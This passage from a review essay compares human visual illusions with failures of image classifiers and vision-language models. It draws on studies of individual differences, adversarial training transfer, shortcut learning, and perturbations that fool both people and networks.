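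Newer models still report things that aren't there. Watanabe (2026), in *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*, drew new versions of 25 illusions and gave them to Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5. In one control for the Kanizsa triangle, the notched discs faced outwards, so people would see no illusory triangle, but the models reported a triangle in 90 to 100 per cent of their answers. In a check before the main experiment, summaries of the models' reasoning included the name of the illusion and its typical answer before the models replied, as one would expect if they were recalling the illusion.

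Simple recall doesn't fully explain Sonnet's answers about the triangle, though. When asked a neutral question, Sonnet reported a triangle less often in the real Kanizsa figures than in the controls, by 45 percentage points when it could reason first. It may also have recalled that the famous triangle isn't really there. Or it may have taken the three discs in the controls as the corners of a triangle, which would be a reasonable reading rather than a fiction.

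Other answers depended much more on the picture. In the Ehrenstein figure, which also produces illusory edges, Sonnet gave the illusory answer far more often when the lines that cause the effect were present. With reasoning, it showed an effect of this kind in 16 of the 25 illusions, even after Watanabe had told it the true answer. When asked for the physical facts, it almost never gave the illusory answer. Sonnet detected real differences of 10 per cent nearly every time, but those pictures lacked the misleading surroundings, so this doesn't repeat Ullman's test.

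An answer that follows the picture can still come from memory. A model might detect which way the fins point in a Müller-Lyer figure and recall which line people say looks longer. Watanabe accepts that the experiment can't rule this out. An unfamiliar illusion is a better test. *Vision-Language Models Reproduce a Human Mental-Extrapolation Bias in the Watanabe Illusion* (2026) reports that models share a human bias on one. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash never named the illusion in 20 attempts each, but named the Kanizsa figure every time. This is good evidence that models can make a human-like error without a remembered description of the illusion. However, the bias concerns how people mentally extend what they see, so the result doesn't show that models complete illusory edges.

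The false triangles and false illusions therefore look mostly like fictions of recall. They can still belong to Gregory's class, because seeing a face in the fire also depends on stored knowledge that goes beyond the evidence. But people who see the face are drawing on what they know faces look like, whereas the models seem to have learned what people write about a well-known figure and to repeat it when a picture resembles that figure.

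## Whether failures in one class share a cause and a remedy

A face seen in a fire, a baseball seen in an abstract pattern and a triangle that a model recalls from its training text can all count as fictions, but they may have little else in common. We can adapt Gregory's call for "litmus tests" into three tests that a useful class should pass. First, people should be able to assign each failure to a single class. Second, an observer who is unusually prone to one failure in a class should also be prone to the others. Third, a remedy for one failure should help with the rest of its class.

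Gregory's classes have not worked well for sorting errors. The perturbed panda fits three of them about equally well, and 186 of the 435 questions in *IllusionVQA* have no clear place among them. The other two tests require data on how errors vary. Psychologists have been collecting such data from people for decades.

### What differences between people can reveal

If two illusions share a cause that is stronger in some people than in others, people who experience one illusion strongly should also experience the other strongly. Psychologists measure this with a correlation, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relationship.

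Noisy measurements hide part of any relationship, because a person who adjusts the same figure twice gives two different answers. The highest correlation that one can expect to observe is

√(reliability of illusion A × reliability of illusion B),

where reliability is the correlation between repeated measurements of one illusion. If the reliabilities are 0.5 and 0.72, the ceiling is 0.6, so an observed correlation of 0.3 could reflect a true one of 0.5.

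A weak correlation doesn't prove that the causes differ, because a shared cause that affects everyone equally would produce no correlation. A strong correlation could also come from something other than the illusions, such as age or how carefully people make the adjustments. Factor analysis is a way to find a few hidden quantities, called factors, that would account for a whole table of correlations rather than a single pair.

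### Distortions in people

In 1976, Coren and colleagues tested 221 people on 45 figures. Their factor analysis produced five factors, which they reduced to two broader ones: illusions of extent, such as length, and illusions of shape or direction. Gregory would have called all of these distortions, so the study subdivided one of his classes rather than comparing the four. According to *Factors underlying visual illusions are illusion-specific but not feature-specific* (Cretenoud, Karimpur and colleagues, 2019), one of the two broad factors consisted mainly of versions of the Müller-Lyer figure. A study that includes many versions of one figure is likely to find a factor for that figure.

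Cretenoud and colleagues therefore compared versions of the same illusion with different illusions. In one experiment they varied only the Ebbinghaus illusion, for example by replacing its disks with squares, footballs or tennis balls, or by making the outer disks rotate. The table shows how many pairs had a correlation above 0.3.

| People | Figures | Pairs from the same illusion | Pairs from different illusions |
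|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 19 versions of the Ebbinghaus illusion | 145 of 171 | None tested |
| 21 | 10 illusions, each in 4 colour or brightness conditions | 60 of 60 | 193 of 720 |
| 20 | 5 illusions, each at 4 orientations | 29 of 30 | 26 of 160 |

They concluded that most illusions "make up their own factor". In the experiment with 20 people, 16 per cent of the pairs from different illusions had correlations above 0.3, but simulations of unrelated illusions produced about 20 per cent by chance. In the experiment with 21 people, the share was 27 per cent against about 15 by chance, so some weak links may be real. Correcting for noise raised the observed shares to 32 and 55 per cent.

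Larger samples have given similar results. In *About individual differences in vision*, Grzeczkowski, Clarke and colleagues (2017) analysed 113 people's adjustments of six illusions. Repeated adjustments of the same illusion correlated at between 0.50 and 0.74. Of the 15 pairs of different illusions, only the Ebbinghaus and Ponzo illusions correlated significantly, at 0.23. A single weak factor accounted for 23.6 per cent of the variation, but it mainly reflected age. The Working Memory and Collective Cognition Lab at Ben-Gurion University also found little correlation between three size illusions in experiments with 143 and 69 people, although the measurements of each illusion were highly reliable.

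The most recent study, *Is there a neural common factor for visual illusions?* (Jastrzębowska, Ozkirli and colleagues, 2026), also looked for a shared cause in the brain. Earlier work had reported that people with a larger primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to process signals from the eyes, experienced weaker Ebbinghaus, Ponzo and tilt illusions. The 2026 study scanned 30 people and tested them on 13 illusions, but did not reproduce this result.

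Most of the correlations between their illusions were also weak. The exceptions were between versions of the same illusion, and between the extinction and honeycomb illusions, in which people fail to see small shapes away from where they are looking. On average, the correlations were about 31 per cent below the maximum that measurement noise allowed, so noise was probably not the main reason they were weak. But with only 30 people, the study could easily have missed a modest correlation.

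### Evidence for a general factor

Makowski, Te and colleagues (2023), in *A novel visual illusion paradigm provides evidence for a general factor*, came to a different conclusion. They suspected that earlier studies had missed a common factor because people adjusted figures by judging their own experience, and because the figures varied too little. Their 250 participants made quick choices that always had a right answer, such as which of two lines was longer. The researchers separately varied how much the lines really differed and how strongly the surroundings biased people towards the wrong one. Each person completed 1,340 trials covering ten illusions, and the researchers measured how much a stronger illusion raised that person's errors.

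A general factor accounted for 48 per cent of the variation in these scores. Each illusion's loading shows how closely it followed the factor. The loadings were 0.83 for the vertical–horizontal illusion and 0.76 for the Müller-Lyer, but only 0.35 for White's illusion and 0.19 for the Delboeuf, in which a ring changes how large the circle inside it looks. In this kind of model, multiplying two loadings gives the expected correlation between the underlying sensitivities:

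vertical–horizontal and Müller-Lyer: 0.83 × 0.76 ≈ 0.63

White and Delboeuf: 0.35 × 0.19 ≈ 0.07.

The factor could therefore predict a lot about some pairs of distortions and almost nothing about others. Makowski and colleagues also tried sorting the illusions into smaller classes by appearance, according to whether they involved lines, circles, contrast or angles, but this fitted the data worse than a model with a separate factor for each illusion and one general factor above them.

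The general factor might not be specific to illusions. Makowski and colleagues did not give people a similar task without illusions, and they accept that the factor could reflect differences in perceptual or other cognitive skills. All ten illusions were distortions in Gregory's sense, so the study also can't show whether the factor is limited to distortions or extends to ambiguities and fictions.

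Better measurement has not settled which distortions belong together. *Closely matched comparisons suggest that separable processes mediate contextual size illusions* (2025) also made people choose between two options. In its small sample, the Ebbinghaus and Delboeuf illusions correlated strongly, while the Müller-Lyer did not correlate with any other illusion, or even with the ability to tell line lengths apart. Makowski and colleagues had found nearly the reverse, with a high loading for the Müller-Lyer and a very low one for the Delboeuf. *Perceptual similarity and the neural correlates of geometrical illusions* found that the Ebbinghaus and the Müller-Lyer were the closest pair, but their correlation was only 0.08 in the data of Grzeczkowski and colleagues.

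The evidence is somewhat better for separating illusions of geometry from illusions of brightness, both of which Gregory classes as distortions. *Perceptual similarity* found links among geometrical illusions but none between them and a contrast illusion. Illusions of brightness may divide further. *Relationships among lightness illusions uncovered by analyses of individual differences* found separate factors for assimilation, in which a patch seems closer in brightness to its neighbours; contrast, in which it seems further from them; and variants of White's illusion.

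### Ambiguities and fictions in people

These studies mostly stay within a single class. *No common factor for illusory percepts* (Lhotka, Ischebeck and colleagues, 2023) tested 82 adults on two still and two moving ambiguous pictures and two tasks involving pareidolia. For the ambiguous pictures, people held down a key to show which interpretation they were seeing. One was the face–vase picture, and another was a grid of squares in which 16 circles gradually become visible.

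People whose perception flipped slowly for one figure tended to flip slowly for the others, with correlations from 0.30 to 0.66. This gives some support to treating flipping ambiguity as a class. The correlation was strongest between the face–vase picture and the grid, possibly because both depend on separating figure from ground. A narrower cause may therefore explain part of the agreement. Flipping speed is also not an error, and a fixed classifier has no equivalent of it.

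Scores on the two fiction tasks did not correlate. One task measured how well people found animals, faces and bodies hidden in photographs of clouds, woods and man-made objects. The other measured how often they falsely reported faces or letters in pure visual noise. About 30 per cent of people made no false reports in the hardest part of the noise task, so there may have been too little variation to detect a link. Neither task correlated positively with the ambiguous figures.

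For people, then, Gregory's classes predict rather little. A person's susceptibility to the Müller-Lyer illusion predicts their response to the same figure turned on its side well, but their response to a brightness illusion much less well. The case for his classes would be stronger if distortions correlated more with one another than with ambiguities or fictions, but none of these studies measured that directly.

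### Treating models as the people

Researchers can run the same kind of analysis on machines by treating each model as a participant. Zhang and colleagues tested twelve vision-language models, now old, on classic illusions, misleading real scenes and ordinary pictures, but they didn't score Gregory's four classes separately.

Across models, accuracy on classic illusions correlated at 0.93 with accuracy on misleading real scenes, calculated from the published true-or-false scores. But accuracy on classic illusions correlated almost as strongly, at 0.90, with accuracy on pictures with no illusion. Most of the agreement therefore seems to come from some models being better than others at answering questions about pictures, rather than from a shared weakness for illusions.

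The altered illusions that no longer deceive people are an exception. Accuracy on them correlated at about −0.23 with accuracy on the classic ones. This figure is very rough, since there were only 19 altered pictures and five models scored exactly the same, perhaps because they gave the same answer nearly every time. GPT-4o answered 76.5 per cent of the questions about real illusions correctly but only 50 per cent of those about the altered ones.

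A proper test of Gregory's classes would first control for general ability. Researchers could predict a model's score on each failure from its accuracy on ordinary pictures, then check whether the remaining differences between models correlate across failures in the same class. General ability also affects scores in the human studies, which is one reason to doubt that the general factor found by Makowski and colleagues is specific to illusions.

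### Whether one remedy helps with another failure

Changing a model and seeing which errors disappear tests cause more directly than correlation does. In *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) used adversarial training against one kind of perturbation and then attacked the models with others. They used 100 of the ImageNet labels and 32 attacks of five types. Three types limited changes to the pixel values in different ways, one altered the picture in its compressed form, and one stretched it slightly, as if it were printed on rubber.

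Protecting a model against one type of attack did not always protect it against another, and sometimes made it more vulnerable to the other. The result also depended on the strength of the attacks, so a test at a single strength could be misleading about how far the protection extended.

The way researchers measure a perturbation helps to explain this. Suppose an attacker may change each of 150,528 pixel values by up to 4/255. The Euclidean length of the largest permitted change is

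(4/255) × √150,528 ≈ 6.1.

An attacker limited only by this length could instead change 100 values by 0.6 each, for a length of 6. Each change would be about 38 times the largest that the first attacker could make to a single value. Training on many tiny changes does not expose a model to a few large ones. Stretching a picture is different again, because shifting a sharp edge by one pixel can turn a black pixel white, even though people hardly notice the shift.

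All these attacks have much the same result, a picture that people still recognise but the model mislabels. They would therefore fall in the same place in Gregory's table, wherever that is. If a remedy for one attack doesn't reliably work against the others, a remedy that worked for a whole class would be surprising.

More recent results also suggest that remedies have narrow effects. In the 2025 study of visual anagrams, adversarial training hardly helped models recognize an animal from the arrangement of its pieces. Reznik and colleagues concluded in 2026 that robustness to perturbations does not by itself give a model human-like categories. But a remedy can sometimes work in more than one of Gregory's classes. Three of the five models that did best on the abutting gratings had been trained with DeepAugment, which doesn't teach illusory edges directly.

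### Trading noise for fog

Corruptions such as noise and fog are another test of transfer. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, found that adversarial training and training on pictures with random noise both made models better at recognising pictures with some corruptions and worse with others.

They explained the pattern by spatial frequency, or how quickly brightness changes across a picture. Fine grain and sharp edges have high frequencies, while a gradual change from a dark corner to a light one has low frequencies. Random noise adds a lot at high frequencies. Relying less on fine detail can protect a model from noise, and it also helps with blur, which removes such detail. But the model then relies more on low frequencies, where fog and loss of contrast do most of their damage.

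This explanation predicts transfer better than the names of the corruptions do. The same training can help with both noise and blur, even though noise adds detail and blur removes it. A remedy for fog may reduce accuracy on blur, or the reverse, although both can make a scene look vague and Gregory might have put either under ambiguity. People's errors, by contrast, depend more on the difficulty of the picture than on the type of distortion.

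Yin and colleagues suggested training on a more varied set of altered pictures to reduce the trade-off. They found that AutoAugment, a mixture of alterations chosen to improve accuracy on clean pictures, worked well on a standard set of corruptions. Broader training can therefore help with several failures at once, but this doesn't show that they share a cause, because each alteration in the mixture might correct a different weakness.

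### Shortcut learning

A rival scheme classifies failures by what the model learned. A shortcut is a rule that works on pictures like those used in training but fails elsewhere. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) used this idea to connect failures that look very different. A classifier that recognises cows by pasture has learned a shortcut, and so has one that recognises elephants by their skin.

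Researchers can easily test whether a classifier relies on backgrounds by cutting objects out and placing them in new scenes. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) found that classifiers could identify many ImageNet pictures from the background alone. When the researchers chose the most misleading background for each object, models misclassified up to 87.5 per cent of the objects they had otherwise recognised. More accurate models tended to depend less on the background.

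Failures grouped under shortcut learning share a cause, and in a general sense they also share a remedy, because training on pictures that break the link between a cue and a label should weaken any shortcut. Pictures of cows on beaches break the link between cows and pasture, and the repainted photographs used by Geirhos and colleagues broke the link between objects and their usual textures.

Each shortcut may need its own set of pictures to remedy it. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) tested models on pictures with several misleading cues, such as cars shown with both typical backgrounds and typical objects beside them. Methods that reduced reliance on one cue often increased reliance on another. The researchers also found that a watermark could change the labels given by nearly every modern vision model they examined.

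A model that can no longer use pasture to identify cows may rely on the fence beside them instead of learning the animal's shape. So two shortcuts can have the same general cause, a training set in which an easy cue predicts the label, and still need different remedies. The class is also rather broad, since almost any failure on unusual pictures could count as a shortcut if researchers looked for the responsible cue only after seeing the error.

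### Too sensitive or too stable

Another classification divides failures by how the model responds to change. A model is excessively sensitive if its label changes when the object stays the same, as with the perturbed panda. It is excessively invariant if it keeps its label when the object changes, as when someone turns a picture of a 3 into an 8 and the model still labels it "3".

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) showed how these failures can conflict in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. Suppose a model gives the same label to every image within a distance ε of an image x. Suppose also that another image, x′, lies within that distance but shows a different digit:

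‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε, so f(x) = f(x′),

where f(x) is the model's label for x. The two images need different labels, so the model must be wrong about at least one of them. Its promised stability guarantees the error.

Tramèr and colleagues altered handwritten digits enough that people read a different digit, but kept the changes small enough that models still gave the original label. Networks trained to resist small perturbations did worse on these altered digits than ordinary networks did, so a remedy for oversensitivity to small changes had made networks less responsive to changes that matter.

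The argument applies only when the permitted change is large enough to alter the object shown. Changing each pixel value of a clear panda photograph by 4/255 normally leaves a picture of a panda, so a model could in principle keep the same label under such changes without making this error. But training can also teach a model to rely on a cue that stays the same when the object changes, and the model may then keep its label under other changes that do alter the object.

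A network can also be too sensitive and too invariant at once. The enormous confident sets that Salvatore and colleagues measured would produce both failures, since a small change can move a panda picture into the gibbon set, which also contains many different images of static. The division is therefore better for classifying changes between two images than for classifying whole models.

### Typologies of ordinary errors

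Classifiers mislabel ordinary photographs as well as adversarial and artificial pictures. In *When Does Dough Become a Bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) examined every remaining mistake that a few leading models made on a set of ImageNet photographs with more than one permitted label. Nearly half were not mistakes, because the model's answer was also reasonable.

The researchers sorted the real mistakes by probable cause. In some, the model confused two similar categories, such as related breeds of dog. In others, the object had no label of its own and the model picked a similar one. Other mistakes involved the model relying on the surroundings, or an unusual example of an object. The researchers also judged how serious each mistake was and collected 68 obvious ones as a test for later models.

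These categories are useful because they suggest different remedies. A model that confuses two breeds may need more examples of both, while a model that has no label for an object needs more labels. But the reviewers inferred the causes from pictures and labels, and did not test those causes by changing the models.

*Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (Peychev, Müller and colleagues, 2023) automated the sorting of errors and applied it to more than 900 models. A model's overall accuracy strongly predicted the proportion of its errors in every category, and serious errors became a smaller share as accuracy rose. Here too, most of the variation between models seems to follow general ability. The categories can describe what remains to be fixed, but differences between models give little evidence that each category reflects a separate weakness.

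### Five failures under four classifications

The table compares the classifications by applying them to the same five failures: two attacks, two problems with misleading cues and one case of excessive stability. Its entries are judgements based on the definitions, not experimental results.

| Failure | Gregory's appearance class | Shortcut learning | Sensitivity or invariance | Typology of ImageNet errors |
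|---|---|---|---|---|
| A perturbed panda becomes "gibbon" | Ambiguity, distortion or fiction | Yes, if the change uses a predictive pattern | Too sensitive | No clear place |
| An abstract pattern becomes "baseball" | Fiction | Yes, the stitching | Too invariant to the loss of the ball | No clear place |
| The model misses a cow on a beach | No clear place | Yes, the background | Too sensitive to the background | Misleading surroundings |
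| A cat in elephant skin becomes "elephant" | Ambiguity | Yes, the texture | Sensitive to texture, invariant to shape | Unusual example |
| A 3 turned into an 8 keeps its label | Confounded ambiguity | Only if the model relies on a cue that remains | Too invariant | No clear place |

Gregory's scheme groups the elephant-skin cat with the altered digit, since both can count as ambiguities. But training on repainted photographs would not obviously help a model detect that a 3 has become an 8. The scheme also separates the baseball from the cat, although in both cases the model relies on a surface pattern and neglects shape. Training it to require the right shape might help with both.

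Shortcut learning would explain the failures on the baseball, the cow and the cat, and perhaps the panda. If so, more varied training pictures should help with all of them, but pictures designed to correct one failure won't necessarily correct the others. Since mitigating one shortcut can strengthen another, a classifier might even get worse on the cow while improving on the cat.

The division between sensitivity and invariance leads to the riskiest prediction, that stronger protection against the panda attack can harm recognition of the altered digit. Experiments by Tramèr and colleagues support this for digits. However, the division also groups the cow with the panda, and there is little reason to expect adversarial training against tiny pixel changes to help a model that relies on pasture to recognize cows. The ImageNet typology accounts for the cow well but is little help with attacks,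 because it was designed for ordinary photographs.

Researchers could compare these predictions directly by training copies of the same network, one on perturbed pictures, one on varied backgrounds and one on repainted photographs, and then measuring all five failures in each copy. Gregory's classes would gain support if failures in the same row of his table improved together, even after the researchers allowed for changes in general accuracy.

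## Whether people and machines are fooled by the same images

The comparisons so far have been among people or among models. If a class of illusion has a cause that people and models share, they should also make the same mistakes on the same images. Small perturbations seem the least likely to produce such agreement, since people usually see nothing wrong with the image.

### Perturbed pictures at a glance

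Nobody can calculate an attack on a brain directly, so in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) relied on the fact that perturbations that fool one network tend to fool others. They gave each of ten networks a first stage that blurred the picture roughly as the eye does, then designed perturbations to fool all ten at once.

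They then showed the pictures to 38 people for 63 or 71 milliseconds each, followed by a burst of high-contrast patterns to interrupt further processing. Each person chose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog". Each colour value could change by up to 32 steps out of 255, eight times the usual limit on ImageNet, so the perturbations were visible.

People made more mistakes on the perturbed pictures than on the originals. Any visible noise might have this effect, so the researchers also tested pictures with each perturbation turned upside down, which kept the same pixel changes but moved them to the wrong places. Two networks not used to design the perturbations changed their answers on fewer than 1.5 per cent of the pictures with flipped perturbations, while the real attacks succeeded between 57 and 89 per cent of the time. People were also less accurate with the real perturbations than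 with the flipped ones, although the difference was borderline for spiders and snakes.

In another condition, neither of the two answers people could choose was right. For example, they might see an aeroplane that the researchers had perturbed towards "dog" and have to call it a cat or a dog. For all three pairs of animals or vegetables, people chose the label the perturbation targeted more than half the time, so it had done more than make the picture hard to see.

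Elsayed and colleagues concluded that they had found "a new class of illusions" common to people and networks. But people's errors depend on seeing the picture very briefly. With unlimited time, they generally recognised the right animal, whereas the Müller-Lyer lines look unequal however long one looks.

### A small bias without a time limit

The large perturbations in the first experiment might have hidden important parts of the animal. Several of the same researchers later ran a version with cats and dogs and no time limit. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) found error rates of 13.5 per cent for perturbed pictures and 8.9 per cent for flipped controls, so hiding may explain some of the earlier effect.

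Their main experiments used much smaller perturbations, of 2 to 16 steps. People saw two versions of the same picture side by side for as long as they liked and chose the one that looked more like a particular object. Nearly 400 people took part in each experiment. The table gives examples of the questions and the range in which the average bias probably lies.

| The two versions | Question | Bias above 50% | Possible objection |
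|---|---|---|---|
| A cat made more catlike and less catlike to networks | Which is more like a cat? | 3–5 points | One version might just be sharper |
| A picture perturbed towards "cat", and the same picture with the perturbation mirrored | Which is more like a cat? | 5–7 points | One version might look more distorted |
| A picture perturbed towards "cat", and the same picture perturbed towards "truck" | Which is more like a cat, or like a truck? | 5–7 points | The question hardly makes sense |

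The third design is the most convincing because the answers to the same pair of pictures changed with the question. A general preference for the sharper or cleaner version could not produce this result.

But the bias was very small. With changes of 2 steps in the third experiment, people chose the version the attacker intended 52 per cent of the time, while a network the attacker had not used did so 85.3 per cent of the time. If the perturbation determined some answers and the rest were 50-50 guesses, it would have determined 4 per cent of the people's answers and about 71 per cent of the network's. *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* (Elsayed and Mozer, 2024) reports that participants typically felt they were choosing arbitrarily. People made few errors when Veerabadran and colleagues asked them to classify single pictures, even with changes of 16 steps.

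So the perturbations nudged people's choices without changing what they saw. Veerabadran and colleagues think that people and networks are both sensitive to subtle regularities in natural pictures. They doubt that the result depends on networks resembling the anatomy of the visual system, because perturbations from transformers, which are less like the visual cortex than convolutional networks, worked at least as well. In a direct comparison, people preferred the transformers' versions, which contained more changes along edges. These results fit the claim of Ilyas and colleagues that a perturbation contains real evidence for its new label. That evidence may influence people slightly, but it is far too weak to stop them from recognizing a clearly visible panda.

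### Guessing what the machine answered

Agreement between people and machines is easier to find with pictures whose strange features people can see. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, ran eight experiments on fooling images and other attacks. They usually told people that a machine had given surprising answers to some pictures and asked them to guess its answers.

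Zhou and Firestone mainly reported how many people matched the machine more often than chance. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, 2020) reanalysed their data and calculated the average share of pictures on which people matched the machine. The table gives both results.

| Pictures | Choices | People above chance | Average agreement | Expected from guessing |
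|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract patterns | Machine's label or a random one | 98% | 74% | 50% |
| Abstract patterns | Machine's first or second choice | 91% | 62% | 50% |
| Abstract patterns | 48 labels, to guess the machine's | 88% | 10% | 2% |
| Abstract patterns | 48 labels, to answer "What is this?" | 90% | 10% | 2% |
| Static | Eight pictures for each label | 81% | 29% | 12.5% |
| Perturbed digits | Nine other digits | 89% | 16% | 11% |
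| Photographs with a small patch | Two labels | 87% | 73% | 50% |
| Objects with an altered surface | Two labels | 83% | 60% | 50% |

Agreement looks very different under the two measures. In the two experiments with 48 labels and 48 pictures, Zhou and Firestone counted everyone who matched the machine at least twice as above chance, along with half of those who matched it once. Dujmović and colleagues calculated that 45 per cent of people guessing at random would pass this test. None of the 335 people in these experiments matched the machine on half or more of the pictures.

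Even so, 10 per cent is about five times what guessing would give. Dujmović and colleagues found that much of this agreement came from a few pictures. The "chainlink fence" picture, for example, looked like a chainlink fence. In one of these experiments, agreement was no better than chance for 21 of the 48 pictures.

They then ran five experiments of their own. In the first, people chose among four labels for each of ten abstract patterns. They chose the network's label 49.8 per cent of the time when the three wrong labels were random, but only 28.5 per cent when the wrong labels shared an obvious feature with the picture. Guessing would have given 25 per cent. The network labelled one picture, which contained a glowing orange curve, "volcano", and the alternatives were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". People could apparently tell that the picture resembled something glowing and orange,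 but not that it resembled a volcano in particular, whereas the network had been over 99 per cent confident with all 1,000 labels available.

The choice of pictures mattered as much. A network was equally confident about two sets of fooling images for the same ten labels, but people did much better than chance on one set and worse than chance on the other. People were close to chance on patterns that fooled digit classifiers. They were also at chance on new pictures of static that the team made to fool AlexNet and ResNet-18, and they did not do significantly better than chance on any single picture. Images that fooled nearly all of ten networks were no easier for people when the wrong labels were plausible.

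The researchers chose the plausible labels using their own judgement, which may have made the first experiment unusually hard, whereas random labels made Zhou and Firestone's task fairly easy. But the network also had to rank its chosen label above those plausible ones. The results suggest that people and networks respond to some of the same visible features, and that these features are enough for the networks to assign the label of a particular object.

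### Why guessing a label isn't seeing it

A person can pick "bagel" for a golden blob without seeing a bagel. Zhou and Firestone similarly point out that a cloud can look like a dog without appearing to be one, and they think the participants probably didn't recognise most of the pictures in the ordinary sense. They add that a classifier can't express this difference because it must give whichever label fits best.

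This matters especially for Gregory's fictions, such as a face in the fire, which people see without being given a list of possible answers. Someone who guesses "baseball" from a few red stitches may be reasoning about the picture, and Gregory held that the knowledge people use to think is largely separate from the knowledge they use to see. A correct guess shows that the person can find the feature the machine relied on, but not that the feature produces the same error in the person.

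Asking "What is this?" did not remove the problem, because people still had to choose one of the 48 labels. The experiment with static has a further weakness, because people saw all eight pictures throughout and matched them to one label at a time. They got better as they went on. They may have been learning what to look for, but they could also have been eliminating pictures they had already used. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) describes a better design, in which people can answer "Cannot tell" instead of choosing a label, which helps to separate recognition from lucky guesses.

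Zhou and Firestone doubt that anyone could find the gibbon in the perturbed panda, even with only two labels to choose from. They suggest that the reason may be the limits of human eyesight rather than how people recognise objects. Dujmović and colleagues reply that eyesight can't be the main difference, because some attacks use changes of colour or pose that people see clearly and ignore.

### Perturbations from more robust models

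Most of the networks in these experiments had ordinary training. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) found in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* that perturbations designed for networks with adversarial training affect people much more strongly. They showed each perturbed photograph of an animal for 200 milliseconds and asked people to choose among nine categories, such as "dog", "frog" and "crab".

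Each perturbation had a Euclidean length of at most 30, about five times the maximum possible when each colour value can change by up to 4/255. A perturbation of length 30, spread evenly, would change every value by about 20/255. Random changes of this length hardly affected people's answers, and neither did perturbations designed for a standard network. But when the perturbations were designed for an adversarially trained network, about 90 per cent of people's answers no longer matched the original animal.

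Gaziv and colleagues could also perturb a picture towards a particular category, and people then chose that category 60 per cent of the time, compared with about 11 per cent expected from guessing. Blending in a real photograph of the target animal, within the same limit, had almost no effect. The results were similar for viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds. However, people made the same proportion of errors as a similar robust network only when the perturbation was about twice as large.

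These people may not have been fooled. If a perturbation gives a photographed bird the eyes and muzzle of a dog, "dog" may be a reasonable answer. The formula for adversarial examples assumes that the correct label stays the same, which is doubtful when most people change their answer. The experiment therefore shows that the features a robust network uses to recognize a dog are closer to the ones people use than a standard network's are, but it is weaker evidence that robust networks and people share an illusion. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) extends the comparison between robust and standard networks to scans of brain areas that respond to faces, bodies and scenes.

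Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, tested the opposite failure, in which a network treats very different pictures as the same. They adjusted random noise until it produced nearly the same activity in one layer of a network as a natural photograph. The resulting image, which they called a model metamer, also matched the photograph's activity in every later layer, so the network gave both the same label. If people ignored the same differences as the network, they should have recognised the object in the metamer too.

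People could recognise metamers made from the early layers of standard networks. They scored close to chance when sorting metamers from the last layers into 16 categories, and many of these images looked like noise. Training networks on repainted photographs, which makes them rely more on shape, did not make their metamers easier to recognise. Adversarial training did, and training with random perturbations of the same size had no such effect. Metamers from the adversarially trained networks were still harder to recognise than photographs.

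Robustness did not explain the improvement. Among 25 networks with adversarial training, those that resisted attacks better did not have significantly more recognisable metamers. Other networks also tended not to recognise the metamers that people couldn't recognise, so many of the errors were peculiar to one network. These errors resemble the bugs that Crawford and colleagues found, except that here the network responds the same way despite a large change to the image, rather than responding differently after a tiny change.

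### Pictures that set two models against each other

If two models both agree with people on ordinary photographs, one needs pictures on which the models disagree to find out which is more like people. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, proposed designing such pictures. For models A and B and two different labels a and b, a simple measure of how controversial a picture x is would be

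controversy = the smaller of p_A(a | x) and p_B(b | x).

If model A gives "lion" a probability of 0.95 and model B gives "race car" 0.80, the controversy score is 0.80, the lower of the two. If B's probability were only 0.10, the score would be 0.10. A search can start with noise and change the image until the score is high.

A controversial stimulus has an advantage over an ordinary adversarial example, because nobody has to assume the correct label. The two models give incompatible answers, so at least one of them must disagree with people. In the first experiments, on handwritten digits and small photographs, the models that agreed best with people had learned both what each category looks like and how to tell the categories apart. When Golan and colleagues compared two digit classifiers that had learned only to tell the digits apart, people often couldn't recognise the resulting pictures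 at all. This made the comparison less useful, since the classifiers had no label for such pictures.

To avoid that problem, Golan, Reznik and colleagues in 2026 searched the outputs of an image generator trained on ImageNet. They made 1,008 pictures that contained object-like forms. For each picture, two of four robust classifiers gave different labels from a set of eight that included "lion", "container ship" and "race car". Sixty people chose between the two classifiers' labels, with ten people judging each picture.

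The four models matched people's answers 48.6 to 51.3 per cent of the time on the pictures that targeted them. The majority answer of the other nine people matched a person's answer 85.0 to 86.8 per cent of the time. The models' scores were still only 45.3 to 54.5 per cent on pictures that all ten people labelled the same way, and 48.0 to 52.6 per cent when people said they were certain.

The scores had to average about 50 per cent because each answer matched exactly one of the two models. More importantly, all four scores were very close to this average. A model that divided the categories as people do could have scored much higher. Reznik and colleagues simulated such a model, and it scored between 85.5 and 87.9 per cent.

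The result also depends on using pictures designed for the model being tested. On pictures designed for the other models, the same four matched people 64.6 to 72.0 per cent of the time. Another 17 robust models that were not used to make the pictures averaged 67.3 per cent, while two people who saw the same picture agreed 81.3 per cent of the time on average. This 14-point gap is a better estimate of how much robust models differ from people in general, at least on pictures like these. Among the 17 models, the more robust ones showed no sign of agreeing better with people.

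Nobody can search for the pictures that would most mislead a particular person, so people may have similar individual weaknesses. The experiment also covered only eight labels and one kind of adversarial training. Its results are still compatible with those of Gaziv and Feather. Adversarial training keeps a model's label stable for images close to the training photographs, which seems to make the model respond to more of the features that people use. But it provides little guidance about where to separate categories among unfamiliar pictures.

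### Counting errors on the same pictures

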